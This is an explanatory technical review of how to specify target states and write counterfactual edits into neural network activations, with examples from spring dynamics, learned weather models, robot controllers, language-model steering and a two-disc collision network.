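A compromise is to backtrack only when an intervention would produce an unrealistic state. *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bus that brakes suddenly, so that a passenger, Tom, falls and injures Jerry. If we ask what would have happened had Tom not fallen, the interventional answer has him standing still while the bus brakes hard, which is almost impossible and may never appear in the data. A more natural answer has the bus slowing down gradually.

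Their method lists the variable to change together with all its causes, and looks for new values s* that differ as little as possible from the actual values s:

$$\min_{s^*} \lVert s^* - s \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A = a^* \ \text{ and } \ g(s^*) > \varepsilon$$

A is the variable to change and a* is its requested value. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to concentrate the change in a few variables. The function g measures naturalness as the worst result across all variables, based on how usual each value is given the values of its direct causes. In one version, a threshold of ε = 0.05 means that every value must lie between the 5th and 95th percentiles of what its causes normally produce. Hao and colleagues standardise each variable before measuring distance, so the scale depends on the spread of the data instead of the units.

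Suppose a network's training data contain only springs released from rest at various distances and observed seven-eighths of a swing later, so that position and momentum are always equal. A blow that gives (1, 1.732) and an initial push that leads to (0, 2) would both fail the naturalness test. A wider release, which leads to (1.414, 1.414), would pass. If the data also include springs struck just before the observation, the blow may pass too, and the edit can then leave the past unchanged.

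This rule suits trained networks well because it keeps the target close to their training data. Its main drawback is that it treats a relationship that happens to hold in the data as if it were a law. To find out whether the network relies on position or on momentum, an experimenter has to separate the two, which the naturalness test forbids in the release-only data. Hao and colleagues define naturalness by the observed data for practical reasons, and don't claim that theirs is the only correct reading of counterfactuals.

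### Balanced changes in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters have faced this choice for a century. In 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson published the first numerical weather forecast, which he had calculated by hand. It predicted that surface pressure would change by 145 hectopascals in six hours, about a seventh of normal air pressure. Lynch reports in *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction* that he rebuilt the calculation on a computer and got almost the same number. When he adjusted the starting data and ran the same method again, the change fell to less than 1 hectopascal.

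Richardson's starting pressures and winds were inconsistent with each other. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, because the push from high to low pressure nearly cancels the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast* explains that an imbalance between the pressure and wind fields produces large, rapid oscillations known as gravity waves. Restoring the balance before the forecast starts prevents these oscillations. An *American Scientist* review of Lynch's work notes that this changes the observed values only slightly, but in a coordinated way.

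Forecasters now build the coordination into how they correct a forecast with new observations. *Background error covariance modelling*, a paper from the European forecasting centre ECMWF, discusses how to specify the balance between pressure and wind in the statistical model that makes these corrections. Newer methods learn the balance instead. In an example from *A unified neural background-error covariance model for midlatitude and tropical atmospheric data assimilation* (2025), a single observation above Ljubljana puts the 500-hectopascal pressure surface 30 metres higher than forecast. (Meteorologists map the height of a pressure surface where others would map pressure.) The correction raises the surface around the city and adds a matching wind that circulates around the raised area. According to the paper, no such method produces a perfectly balanced result.

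In *Physically Consistent Global Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Machine Learning in Latent Space*, Fan, Fei and colleagues (2025) correct the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the atmosphere's state into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder has learned how the variables are related, a correction spreads sensibly to other variables and to places without observations, even if they treat the numbers in the code as statistically unrelated.

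A balanced change is close to what Hao and colleagues call "natural". Balance is a different kind of constraint from the definition of energy, because air with low pressure and no wind is physically possible. The real atmosphere would respond to that state with waves and then settle. Forecasters avoid unbalanced changes because they produce a state the atmosphere wasn't in. An experimenter might make one deliberately to test whether a network predicts the right response.

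### Unbalanced changes in learned weather models

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) edited the input of Pangu-Weather, a network trained on records of past weather. They didn't edit its activations, but they faced the same choice about which variables to change. They started from an average winter and subtracted the network's drift at each step, so that the state would stay constant without a disturbance. Then they lowered the 500-hectopascal surface by up to 100 metres over the North Pacific and left every other variable, including the wind, unchanged.

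After one hour, a wind of about 5 metres per second was blowing into the low. After three hours, it had reached about 10 metres per second and was turning clockwise, as expected from the Earth's rotation. After six hours, it blew almost along the lines of equal height, and the low was only 58 metres deep. The timing is physically plausible, since at that latitude the Earth's rotation would take about nine hours to turn a swinging pendulum by a quarter circle. This is good evidence that the network can handle at least one unbalanced state, although Hakim and Masanam didn't run a physics-based model for comparison. They also used separately trained versions of the network for the one-hour, three-hour and six-hour steps, so the three snapshots don't show one network settling gradually.

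In another experiment, they used regression to estimate how every variable tends to vary with the 500-hectopascal height at the same place, and changed all the variables together. The low travelled east, and a realistic storm developed at the surface. Regression works here because wind and height are almost linearly related. It would fail for the spring's energy. If the data cover each circle evenly, the average position and momentum are the same at every energy, so a regression would leave both unchanged.

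Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, made a harsher change to four learned weather models. They let each model run freely for 30 days, after which its forecast had little to do with the actual weather. For the next 30 days, they replaced only its temperatures with the recorded ones every six hours. Each model therefore had temperatures from one weather situation and winds from another. In 1969, the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues found that a physics-based model given temperatures in this way could recover much of the wind.

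Three of the learned models could too. Compared with runs that received no temperatures, the error in the east-west wind, averaged over all levels, fell by 42 percent in Prithvi WxC, 39 percent in Aurora and 18 percent in FourCastNet V2. The fourth model, GraphCast, broke down when Diggikar and colleagues replaced the temperature at all 37 of its levels. By day 60, its wind near the South Pole was almost 1,900 metres per second. When they left out the 11 highest levels, the east-west wind improved by 11 to 35 percent at every level they saved, though the height of the pressure surfaces still got worse at many of them. Replacing the wind or the height at all 37 levels caused no such breakdown. Diggikar and colleagues don't know why, but the contrast shows that when one variable is overwritten and the others are left to adjust, the choice of variable can determine whether the model breaks down.

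Three of the models, including GraphCast, take two frames as input, so the experiment also involves choosing whether to edit the earlier one. At the first replacement, Diggikar and colleagues corrected only the newer frame, so the temperature seemed to jump within six hours. From the second replacement on, both frames contained recorded temperatures. Diggikar and colleagues maintained their change for a month, whereas Hakim and Masanam made theirs once.

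Whether a balanced target is also a natural one depends on the network. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) finds about the same degree of geostrophic balance in three learned models as in weather records smoothed to the same level of detail. From the earliest processing layers onward, the unbalanced part of the large-scale wind is at most a fifth of the balanced part. Editing height but not wind at one of those layers would probably give later layers a combination they seldom receive. But *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model to capture physical balances* (2026) reports a network whose winds during Storm Poly were much further from balance than those of a physics-based model. Smoothing the output removed most of the difference. An experimenter who wants a natural target should therefore measure the balance in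 the network's unedited forecasts.

### What a paper has to state

A target is well defined if a reader can calculate it from the original state. For example, a paper could say, "At this step only, we raised the energy to 2 by increasing the momentum in its current direction, and left the position and all earlier frames unchanged." Only x = 1 and p = 1.732 fit this description, and a correct network should then predict that the mass will be at 1.17 a tenth of a time unit later. "We raised the energy from 1 to 2" is not enough, nor is "we used a donor with an energy of 2", unless the paper also gives the donor's position, momentum and earlier frames.

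That sentence names the variables that describe the state and specifies what stays fixed, what adjusts and in which direction. It also gives the time of the change, how long it lasts and what happens to the past. A paper that uses the nearest state must also define how it measures distance, including the scale and the time at which the measure applies. One that uses natural states must describe the data and threshold that define them. If several targets remain, the paper should list them or give the probability of sampling each one. It should also state what the experimenters do when no state satisfies the request.

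Experimenters need to choose the target state before they look at the predictions. A tenth of a time unit after an edit that sets the energy to E = 2, every position from −2 to 2 is correct for some state with that energy, so someone who chooses the target afterwards can count almost any output as a success.

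## Writing the target state into activations

Once the experimenter has a target state, they have to change the activations so that the rest of the network continues as if it had received that state. Let s be the original state, s′ the target, and g the function by which the earlier layers turn a state into activations, so that h = g(s). For the target, the network itself would compute g(s′), so the edit to add is

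$$\Delta h = g(s') - g(s) \approx J\,\Delta s$$

Here Δs is the change in state, and J, the Jacobian of g, lists how fast each activation changes with each primitive coordinate. The approximation holds for small changes. Activations also carry details that the state leaves out, such as camera noise. Adding a difference to h keeps those details, while overwriting it with a typical activation for s′ would erase them. Nobody has a simple formula for g in a trained network, so practical methods estimate the difference from examples.

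### The consistent edit for the spring

Suppose one layer holds exactly three numbers, h = (x, p, E). The spring at x = 1 and p = 1 gives (1, 1, 1). Overwriting the energy with 2 gives (1, 1, 2), which matches no possible state of the spring. A later layer that computes the next position from x and p would still return 1.09, the same as before the edit. But a layer that computes the width of the swing from E would return the width for an energy of 2.

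If the target is the nearest state with that energy, x = p = 1.414, the consistent edit adds (0.414, 0.414, 1) and gives (1.414, 1.414, 2). If the target has the original position instead, the edit adds (0, 0.732, 1).

The Jacobian version approximates the change in energy as x Δx + p Δp. For the nearest state this is 0.828, so a straight step along the tangent ends at (1.414, 1.414, 1.828). The energy is 0.172 too low, which is half of Δx² + Δp². This error grows with the square of the step length, so halving the step reduces it to 0.043. Taking ten small steps to the same target and recalculating the Jacobian after each one reduces the total error to 0.017.

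In a trained network, the curvature can be severe. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) used a linear approximation around the two-disc network's original hidden state to predict how a velocity edit would change the next eight steps. At full edit size, the median error ranged from 19 to 116 percent of the actual change, depending on the trained copy of the network and on whether the edit affected a collision. Their approximation maps the hidden state to future steps, while the spring calculation maps the physical state to activations, but both fail for large edits because the slope changes as the edit grows.

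Overwriting the energy and then moving to the nearest possible activation gives a state that a real spring could have, but its energy isn't the one the experimenter asked for. For example, the nearest possible activation to (1, 1, 2) is about (1.325, 1.325, 1.755).

### Steering along a probe direction

Bhardwaj and colleagues write the usual steering edit as

$$h^* = h + \frac{q' - q}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

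where w contains the probe's weights, q is the current value of the quantity and q′ is the requested one. This is the smallest change that moves the probe's reading by the requested amount, which is also its weakness, because the weights that read a quantity best need not point the way activations move when the quantity changes.

Steering along a probe's weight vector can change variables other than the one the probe measures. Suppose a network has two activations, where the first equals a ball's upward speed plus its height and the second equals its height. A ball at 2 metres rising at 3 metres per second gives (5, 2). A perfect probe for speed subtracts the second activation from the first, so its weight vector is w = (1, −1). A ball at the same height rising at 5 metres per second would give (7, 2), so changing only the speed means moving the activations along (1, 0). Steering along w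 until the probe reads 5 gives (6, 1) instead, which also lowers the ball from 2 metres to 1.

A formula that Haufe and colleagues published in 2014 for brain imaging converts the reading direction into the direction of movement:

$$a \propto \Sigma\, w$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how they vary together. If speed and height vary independently with equal variance, the formula correctly turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls w the filter and a the pattern. Subtracting the average activation of slow balls from that of fast ones gives a simple estimate of the pattern.

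Patterns are also more repeatable than weight vectors. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fitted each probe five times on overlapping parts of its data and compared the two least similar results. The median cosine similarity between weight vectors was 0.82 in one language model and 0.84 in another, where 1 means the same direction. For patterns and differences of averages, it was 0.99.

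Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the distinction affects outputs. They built a range of directions from a strong probe to the difference of averages, and used each to read and steer truthfulness and sentiment in three language models. They compared directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that none could win just by being pushed harder. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was. The best steering direction was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference of averages by 27 to 56 percent, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matching texts for probing and steering.

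The pattern describes how activations change on average across the data, without holding the other physical variables fixed. If fast balls in the training set also tend to be higher, the pattern for speed raises the ball too. The problem is worse for energy, where the edit can produce an impossible state. In evenly spread data, the spring's position and momentum average to zero at each energy, so the averages for E = 1 and E = 2 are (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Adding their difference, (0, 0, 1), to (1, 1, 1) again gives the impossible (1, 1, 2).

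*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) proposes dual steering, which uses a probe to change one concept while changing others as little as possible. This suits concepts that can vary separately. Energy depends on position and momentum, so an experimenter editing energy would want to choose which of the two changes, instead of minimising both changes.

### Copying values from other runs

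A donor can supply the new value. If U is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, the edit that replaces only the part of h lying in those directions is

$$h^* = h + U U^{\top} (h_{\text{donor}} - h)$$

When U has a single column, this is the one-direction swap that Liao and Cao used on the pendulum. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search learns U. The experimenter specifies what the network should output after each swap, and training adjusts U, but not the network's weights, until the swaps produce those outputs. The search therefore needs many pairs of runs and the correct output for each pair, which for an energy edit depends on the target state.

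Swapping a learned subspace can still combine incompatible values, as in Grant and colleagues' proof about swapped coordinates. Suppose the subspace contains a spring's momentum and energy but not its position, and the run being edited has x = 1. A donor at x = 0 and p = 2 has an energy of 2, so the swap gives (x, p, E) = (1, 2, 2), but a spring with that position and momentum has an energy of 2.5. A donor at x = 1 and p = 1.732 gives (1, 1.732, 2), which is consistent because the two runs already agree on everything outside the subspace. A sufficiently flexible search can also produce the right outputs without finding anything the network normally uses. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest restricting the search to curves and surfaces fitted to natural activations, which would rule out some of these solutions.

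Copying the donor's whole layer avoids inconsistent combinations of values, since the network computed them all together. The donor must then match the original run on every variable that should stay fixed, including the earlier frames if the network reads them. A simulator can produce such a run, but recorded data rarely contain one. For the two discs, seven numbers have to match when one velocity changes. If those numbers were independent and evenly spread, and each had to match to within 5 percent of its range in either direction, about one run in ten million would qualify.

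Liu and Chen use their simulator to make matched pairs. Both runs share the same history and the same measurement noise, and only the observation at the moment of the edit contains a different velocity. The network processes it normally, which gives the native counterfactual activations, and the exact edit is

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{counterfactual}} - h$$

Adding the whole difference only reproduces the donor's prediction, so the difference is more useful as training data. With enough pairs, an experimenter can train a model to predict the difference for a new run from the original state and the requested edit. Liu and Chen do this for velocity with a small set of directions.

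The prediction needs the original state because the same change in momentum requires different edits in different states. Raising the spring's momentum by 0.732 at a fixed position raises its energy by 1 if p = 1, but lowers it by 0.464 if p = −1, because the push then slows the mass. The average change over equal numbers of both cases is 0.268, which is wrong for either spring. A single steering vector for "more momentum" gives this kind of error wherever the activations encode energy.

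### Moving along a fitted manifold

Instead of estimating a single direction, an experimenter can fit the curve or surface on which natural activations lie and move along it. In the weekday experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues recorded activations at layer 28 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, and kept the 64 dimensions with the most variation. They averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer and drew a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, through the seven averages. If s(u) is the point on the curve at coordinate u, a fraction t of the way between two days is

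$$h_{\text{straight}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1 \qquad h_{\text{curved}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

They fitted another curve to the model's natural outputs, the probabilities it gives to each day, and added up how far the outputs strayed from that curve along a path of 50 edits. The totals for straight and curved paths were 0.93 and 0.34 for days, 1.09 and 0.36 for months, 6.95 and 2.42 for letters of the alphabet, and 13.49 and 5.21 for ages. On average, the outputs strayed 2.8 times as far along straight paths as along curved ones.

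Part of that gap may arise because the two methods replaced different amounts of the activation. On the straight paths, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages, which erased whatever else the question had put there. On the curved paths, they replaced only the 64-dimensional part and kept the rest. A second test doesn't depend on that comparison. They started from a straight path and used an optimiser to bend it until the outputs matched natural ones, keeping the rest of each activation unchanged. The optimised paths lay much closer to the fitted curve than the straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for weekdays. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24.

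Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether points between the days mean anything to the model. They use an edit that keeps the rest of the activation:

$$h^* = h + s(u') - c$$

where c is the average activation for the original day. This has the form g(s′) − g(s). When they moved around the loop at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the output changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction associated with early and late times changed it by between one and two hours. Ordinary text didn't fill the gaps between days either. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle.

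There are only seven weekdays, so this may not carry over to continuous variables like position or speed. With a physical simulator, an experimenter can fit a curve through the activations for x = 1 and x = 2, then run the network on x = 1.5 and check directly whether its activations lie on the curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues include one physical task, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They trained a recurrent network, which updates a hidden state at every step, to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. They recorded activations from the part of the network that processes each frame, averaged them over small ranges of car position, and fitted a curve through the averages. When they moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the car became blurred or unclear in the predicted frames and then jumped to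 the end position. Moving the activations along the curve instead carried the car smoothly up the hill.

The decoded frames are the best evidence from this task. The average distance from the fitted curve was 2.22 on straight paths and 0.20 on curved ones, but the curved paths were designed to stay close to that curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared outputs numerically, but they calculated position probabilities from the distance between an activation and the averages used to fit the curve, so the comparison doesn't measure the network's own predictions.

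The curve also has no coordinate for velocity. Each average mixes cars that were moving left and right through the same stretch of the valley, so moving along the curve sets a new position, but the velocity depends on the mix in the data. Averaging is a bigger problem for the spring's energy, because the curve runs through the averages (0, 0, E), and the only possible spring state among them is the motionless one. The edit from E = 1 to E = 2 is again (0, 0, 1).

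The solution is to fit a surface with one coordinate for each independent variable. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for a language model that read long random walks over words placed on a 5-by-5 grid. Moving the activations along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted row and left the column nearly unchanged. For the spring, the coordinates would be x and p, and every point on the surface would have the energy that matches its x and p.

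Every point on the surface is a consistent state, but the route between two states depends on the surface's coordinates. A straight line in activation space from (1, 1, 1) to (−1, −1, 1) has its midpoint at (0, 0, 1), which matches no state. If the route follows the surface using coordinates x and p, the midpoint is a motionless spring, (0, 0, 0). If the coordinates are energy and angle, the spring keeps its energy of 1 and the midpoint is (1, −1, 1) or (−1, 1, 1), depending on the direction of rotation.

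Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, list what any curved edit requires: a function φ that maps new activations to coordinates in which straight moves make sense, and an approximate inverse. Since the inverse returns only the part of the activation on the fitted surface, they add back what it missed:

$$h^* = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h) + \alpha z\big) + \big[h - \varphi^{-1}(\varphi(h))\big]$$

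Here z is the direction of the move in the new coordinates and α is its size. In tests on artificial surfaces in 512 dimensions, the advantage over straight steering grew with the curvature. On the most curved surfaces, the edited points were about a third as far from the surface as they were with straight steering. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) learns the surface from the data instead of drawing it through labelled averages. This helps when nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, but with physical data the experimenter usually does.

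### Measuring the error against the true counterfactual

Bhardwaj and colleagues turn their test of steerability into a measure of error. For each input, they compare the robot movements the network produces after the edit with those it would produce if the input itself had changed:

$$R_S = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} d\big(\pi(h_k^*),\ \pi(h_k^{\text{counterfactual}})\big)$$

K is the number of inputs, π turns activations into a distribution of movements, and d measures the difference between two distributions. A value of zero means the edit has the same effect on the output as the real change. To calculate this value properly, the experimenter needs the changed input, which for a physical quantity again requires a full target state.

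Bhardwaj and colleagues had to approximate in their own experiment, so they advanced the decoded task progress by a fifth of the task and compared the resulting movement with one from a later moment in the recorded demonstration. The edited movements were much further from that reference than the unedited ones were. The edit changed the progress reading at the first layer, but probes at the later layers showed no change. The later layers may recompute progress from the image, or they may not respond to the direction that the first probe uses.

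Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, study another robot controller, OpenVLA-OFT, and measure effects in millimetres. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. They kept the simulated scene fixed, edited the activations entering the final part of the model (the action head), and simulated the movements that came out. One of their directions came from a static probe, which reads a quantity such as the height of a mug at the present moment. For another, they fitted a probe that predicts how a movement will change the quantity, then used the action head's own derivatives to find the change in activations that would produce such a movement:

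$$z = D^{\top} \lambda$$

λ lists how the quantity responds to each feature of the movement, and D lists how those features respond to the activations. As a reference, they found the best local direction with the simulator. The table gives the median change in the quantity between a strong negative and a strong positive push, in millimetres:

| Quantity to increase | Simulator's best direction | Direction through the action head | Static probe | Random |
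|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the gripper | +9.5 | +9.8 | −4.2 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | +12.9 | +12.9 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to the plate | +12.3 | +11.9 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the gripper to the yellow-and-white mug | +9.4 | +9.3 | +2.9 | −0.4 |

The direction through the action head matched the simulator's almost exactly and raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 cases. Using the movement probe without the action head recovered 4 to 75 percent of the effect. The static probe often moved the quantity the wrong way, and Jeong and colleagues conclude that being able to decode a quantity isn't enough to control it.

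Their result is strong evidence about control, but it doesn't settle whether the static edit changed the state that the network represents. A controller that receives false evidence that its gripper is too high should lower it, so the change of −4.2 millimetres would be the right response if the edit meant "the gripper is higher now". Bhardwaj and colleagues' test could settle this by comparing the controller's movements after the edit with its movements when it is shown a scene with a higher gripper. Jeong and colleagues' successful direction instead concerns future movement, since it shows which change in activations makes the robot raise its gripper.

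### Where the edit has to be written

A correct edit can fail because the network keeps the old state somewhere else. Recurrent networks are the simplest to edit in this respect. In Liu and Chen's network, only the 192 numbers of the hidden state pass from one time step to the next, and the network receives no observations after the edit. The old velocity isn't stored anywhere else, so a single edit at one time step can replace the whole state.

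Even here, the experimenter has to find the whole state. Chen and Liu also tested an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that has a separate memory called the cell state. Theirs had 192 hidden numbers and another 192 in the cell state. Only the hidden numbers feed the part that outputs positions and velocities. Editing only those could change the immediate output but leave the old motion in the cell state, which the network uses in the next step. Chen and Liu therefore treat all 384 numbers as the state.

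In the valley network of Wurgaft and colleagues, the edited activations describe only the current frame. If the car were moved in those activations and the network continued normally, the car's old position would remain in the recurrent hidden state, which comes later and still contains information from earlier frames. It would also remain in the current frame itself, to which the network adds a correction to predict the next frame.

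Transformers, the architecture of most current language models and many video models, keep separate activations for each part of the input. At every layer, the activations for the newest frame can depend on those for earlier frames. Suppose a transformer receives the spring's last two positions, 0.895 and 1, a tenth of a time unit apart, which imply a speed of about 1.05. The experimenter writes a momentum of 1.732 into the newest frame's activations at a middle layer. Later layers can still access the older position, and if they use it to recalculate the speed, the edit may have little effect.

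The experimenter could write the edit at a later layer, after the network has finished combining the frames, but this leaves less computation after the edit to test. Gupta and colleagues found that changes made close to the output affect it rather directly, which is why moving around the weekday loop looked smooth at layer 28 and step-like at layer 2.

The experimenter can also edit the older frame. An undisturbed spring that reaches x = 1 with p = 1.732 was at 0.822 a tenth of a time unit earlier, so the experimenter would replace 0.895 with 0.822 in the older frame's activations. The frames then agree with the momentum, but the edit no longer represents a blow. The network can handle a blow with the older frame unchanged only if its training data include blows.

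During a rollout, the network's own predictions gradually replace the old frames. If the edit works, the first prediction is 1.17, and the next two-frame input is 1 and 1.17, which fits the new momentum. With an input of k frames, the last conflicting frame disappears after k − 1 predictions. But if the edit has no effect and the network predicts 1.09, the new frame matches the old speed and the edit is lost.

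New observations can also undo an edit. A robot's next camera image shows the actual scene, whatever the experimenter wrote into the activations. Jeong and colleagues therefore recalculated and reapplied their edit each time the robot planned its next movements. After 2.4 seconds, the gripper was 9 centimetres from the white mug when the edit steered it towards the mug, 11.8 without an edit, and 20 when the edit steered it away. Repeating the edit makes sense there because the aim is to control the robot over time.

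## Velocity edits in a model of colliding objects

Liu and Chen tested velocity edits in a network that models two colliding discs. They edited the hidden state once to change one component of one disc's velocity, then let the network predict the next 12 steps by itself. This is a stricter test than repeating the edit at every step, which can control the network's output without replacing the state it predicts from. Their simulator could calculate the correct future for every edit, so they could check whether the predicted discs moved as they should have with the new velocity.

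The target state is easy to specify here because a velocity component can change alone, but it is hard to make that change in the network's 192 hidden numbers.

### The discs and the network

The discs have a radius of 0.25 and bounce off each other and off the walls of a square arena. Each step lasts 0.25 time units, so the 12 predicted steps cover 3 time units. The network receives both discs' positions and velocities, with a little noise, for the first five steps. After two steps with no input, it receives one final observation. Liu and Chen edit the hidden state at that observation. The edit represents a kick that changes one velocity component by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264 in either direction, but leaves the earlier observations and both discs' current positions unchanged.

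This design makes the edit easier than it would be in most networks. The network receives velocities as inputs, so it doesn't have to compute them from successive positions. Half of the training runs also contained kicks of the same kind, so the network had already learned to continue a run after one.

The layout of the hidden state affects several of the results. The state has 192 numbers, with 64 for each of the two discs and 64 that they share. Of each disc's 64 numbers, 48 carry its history forward. The network recomputes the other 16 at every step from that history, the shared numbers and any new observation. A new observation therefore affects only those 16 numbers at first and spreads to the rest on the next step. If two runs have the same history and differ only in one disc's last observed velocity, their hidden states at that moment differ in at most 16 numbers.

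### Checking the network before editing it

Liu and Chen first checked that the network could predict the consequences of a kick that arrived through its input. They compared three runs with the simulator or with each other:

- The unedited run should match the simulator's unedited future.
- A run that receives the changed velocity in its last observation should match the simulator's changed future. Its hidden state is the native counterfactual.
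- Adding the full difference between those two hidden states to the unedited run should reproduce the native counterfactual's predictions.

The last comparison should succeed by definition, so it tests little more than the editing code. It succeeded in all 1,536 cases on three trained copies of the network that were not used to develop the method. The other two comparisons are informative, and at least 92.2 percent of cases passed in each, above the 80 percent that Liu and Chen had required.

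A case passed only if it met all five criteria. Three limited the error in the edited velocity, the errors in 13 derived quantities such as relative velocity and kinetic energy, and the error over all 12 predicted steps. The other two limited changes to quantities that the kick should not have affected and violations of the laws of motion, such as overlapping discs. Liu and Chen scored cases without a collision separately from cases in which the discs collided in the unedited run and the kick changed what happened afterwards.

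A network can fail this kind of check even when probes can read the relevant quantity from it. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three copies of LeWorldModel, a network that predicts its own encoding of the next video frame. The copies were trained on videos of a simulated running robot, and a probe could read the robot's current speed with an R² of about 0.6. Vakalis then measured how different motor commands changed the speed five steps later and compared these changes with the network's predictions. The predictions had an R² between −6.3 and −3.4, much worse than predicting no effect. If editing the speed in this network produced the wrong future, the edit might not be the cause, because the network also mispredicts the effects of motor commands when nothing has been edited.

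Chen and Liu later excluded one of ten trained copies of the two-disc network on these grounds. That copy passed only 75 percent of the collision-free cases when it received a changed velocity through its input.

### From a request to four coefficients

To calculate edits without running the network on each changed state, Liu and Chen collected 1,024 matched pairs of runs for each trained copy. One run in each pair included a kick to one velocity component and the other did not, and they subtracted one run's hidden state from the other's. A singular value decomposition of these differences gave a set of perpendicular directions, ordered by how large the differences were along each. They kept the first few directions as the columns of a matrix U.

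Next, they fitted a map from the request to an amount of movement along each direction. The request e has four entries, one for each velocity component of each disc, and the original state s has eight. With four directions, the map returns four coefficients c:

$$c = A e + B s + b, \qquad h^* = h + U c$$

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, sets A, B and b so that c matches the real hidden differences as closely as possible. After that, the experimenter needs only the request and the simulator's record of the original state.

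The same velocity request needs different edits in different states, so the term Bs adjusts the edit to the original state. This adjustment is limited because Bs doesn't depend on the request and Ae doesn't depend on the state. Changing the request from 0 to 0.264 therefore shifts the activations by the same amount in every state.

That would be wrong for a network whose activations encode kinetic energy. A rightward kick of 0.264 adds 0.114 to the kinetic energy of a disc of mass 1 moving right at 0.3, but removes 0.044 if the disc is moving left at 0.3. The term Bs could be tuned to get both changes right, but the map would then be wrong for kicks to the left. An exact map would also return no edit for a request of zero, whereas this one returns Bs + b, which is generally not zero. Liu and Chen's control with a zero request behaved like an unedited run, so this offset did no visible harm.

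The success of such a simple map suggests that interactions between the state and the requested edit matter little for these predictions, but it doesn't show that every derived quantity in the activations changed consistently. Liu and Chen score kinetic energy, but they calculate it from the positions and velocities that the network outputs, so it always agrees with them. If the hidden state also encodes energy separately, that value could have stayed the same without affecting the score.

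### Results for one velocity component

Liu and Chen tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 directions on three development copies of the network. Four was the smallest number that passed on at least two of the three copies. Four was also the smallest number that passed when they skipped the map and projected the real hidden difference onto the directions, so one and two directions were too few even with the right coefficients.

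Four directions make sense here because an experimenter can request changes to four velocity components. If each component moved the activations along its own direction, the edits would need exactly four directions. Liu and Chen didn't test three, and they warn against treating four as the dimension of the network's state. The network also has to keep track of positions, which these edits don't change.

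They then fixed every setting and trained three new copies. Each copy needed its own directions and its own map, because separately trained networks arrange their hidden numbers differently. The table gives the share of cases that met all five criteria, out of 256 in each cell:

| New copy | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

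Copy 3 missed the 80 percent requirement in the cases without a collision. The other two copies passed in all cases, which was enough under the rule Liu and Chen had set in advance.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the tolerances are wide compared with the smaller kicks. In cases without a collision, the edited velocity may be wrong by 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and the axis, so an unedited run could pass when the kick is 0.066 or 0.132. Liu and Chen report the three kick sizes together. If the sizes were equally common, an unedited run could pass up to two thirds of these cases, not far below copy 3's 71.1 percent. Copy 1 would then have passed at least 60 percent of the cases with the largest kick, and copy 2 all of them. The results are good evidence that the edit works in copies 1 and 2, but weak evidence that it works in copy 3.

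The control edits support the same conclusion. Editing the wrong disc or editing at the wrong time did not produce the requested future, and random edits of equal length failed on all three copies. The random edit is a weak control, though, because most of its length is in numbers that a real observation would have left unchanged at that moment, which makes it clearly off-manifold. The wrong-disc edit is a better comparison because it changes the kind of numbers that a real kick changes.

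Liu and Chen also applied the directions and map fitted at step 7, unchanged, at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9. At least two of the three copies passed at each step.

### Two components at once

A kick can change both velocity components of a disc. The map automatically adds the coefficients for the two separate kicks and subtracts the offset once, since the sum counts it twice. The resulting edit may not work, because the network's response to the combined kick may not equal the sum of its responses to the separate ones.

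Liu and Chen tested velocity edits on 101 new cases in each of three copies of the network that had trained on single-component kicks only, using a map also fitted to single-component kicks. The median pass rate was 90.1 percent, compared with 97.0 percent when the network received the changed velocities through its input. In three copies that had also trained on two-component kicks, the rates were 98.0 percent for edits and 99.0 percent for changed inputs. An edit for a kick of equal size in the wrong direction did not reproduce the intended effect, so not just any push on the right disc would work.

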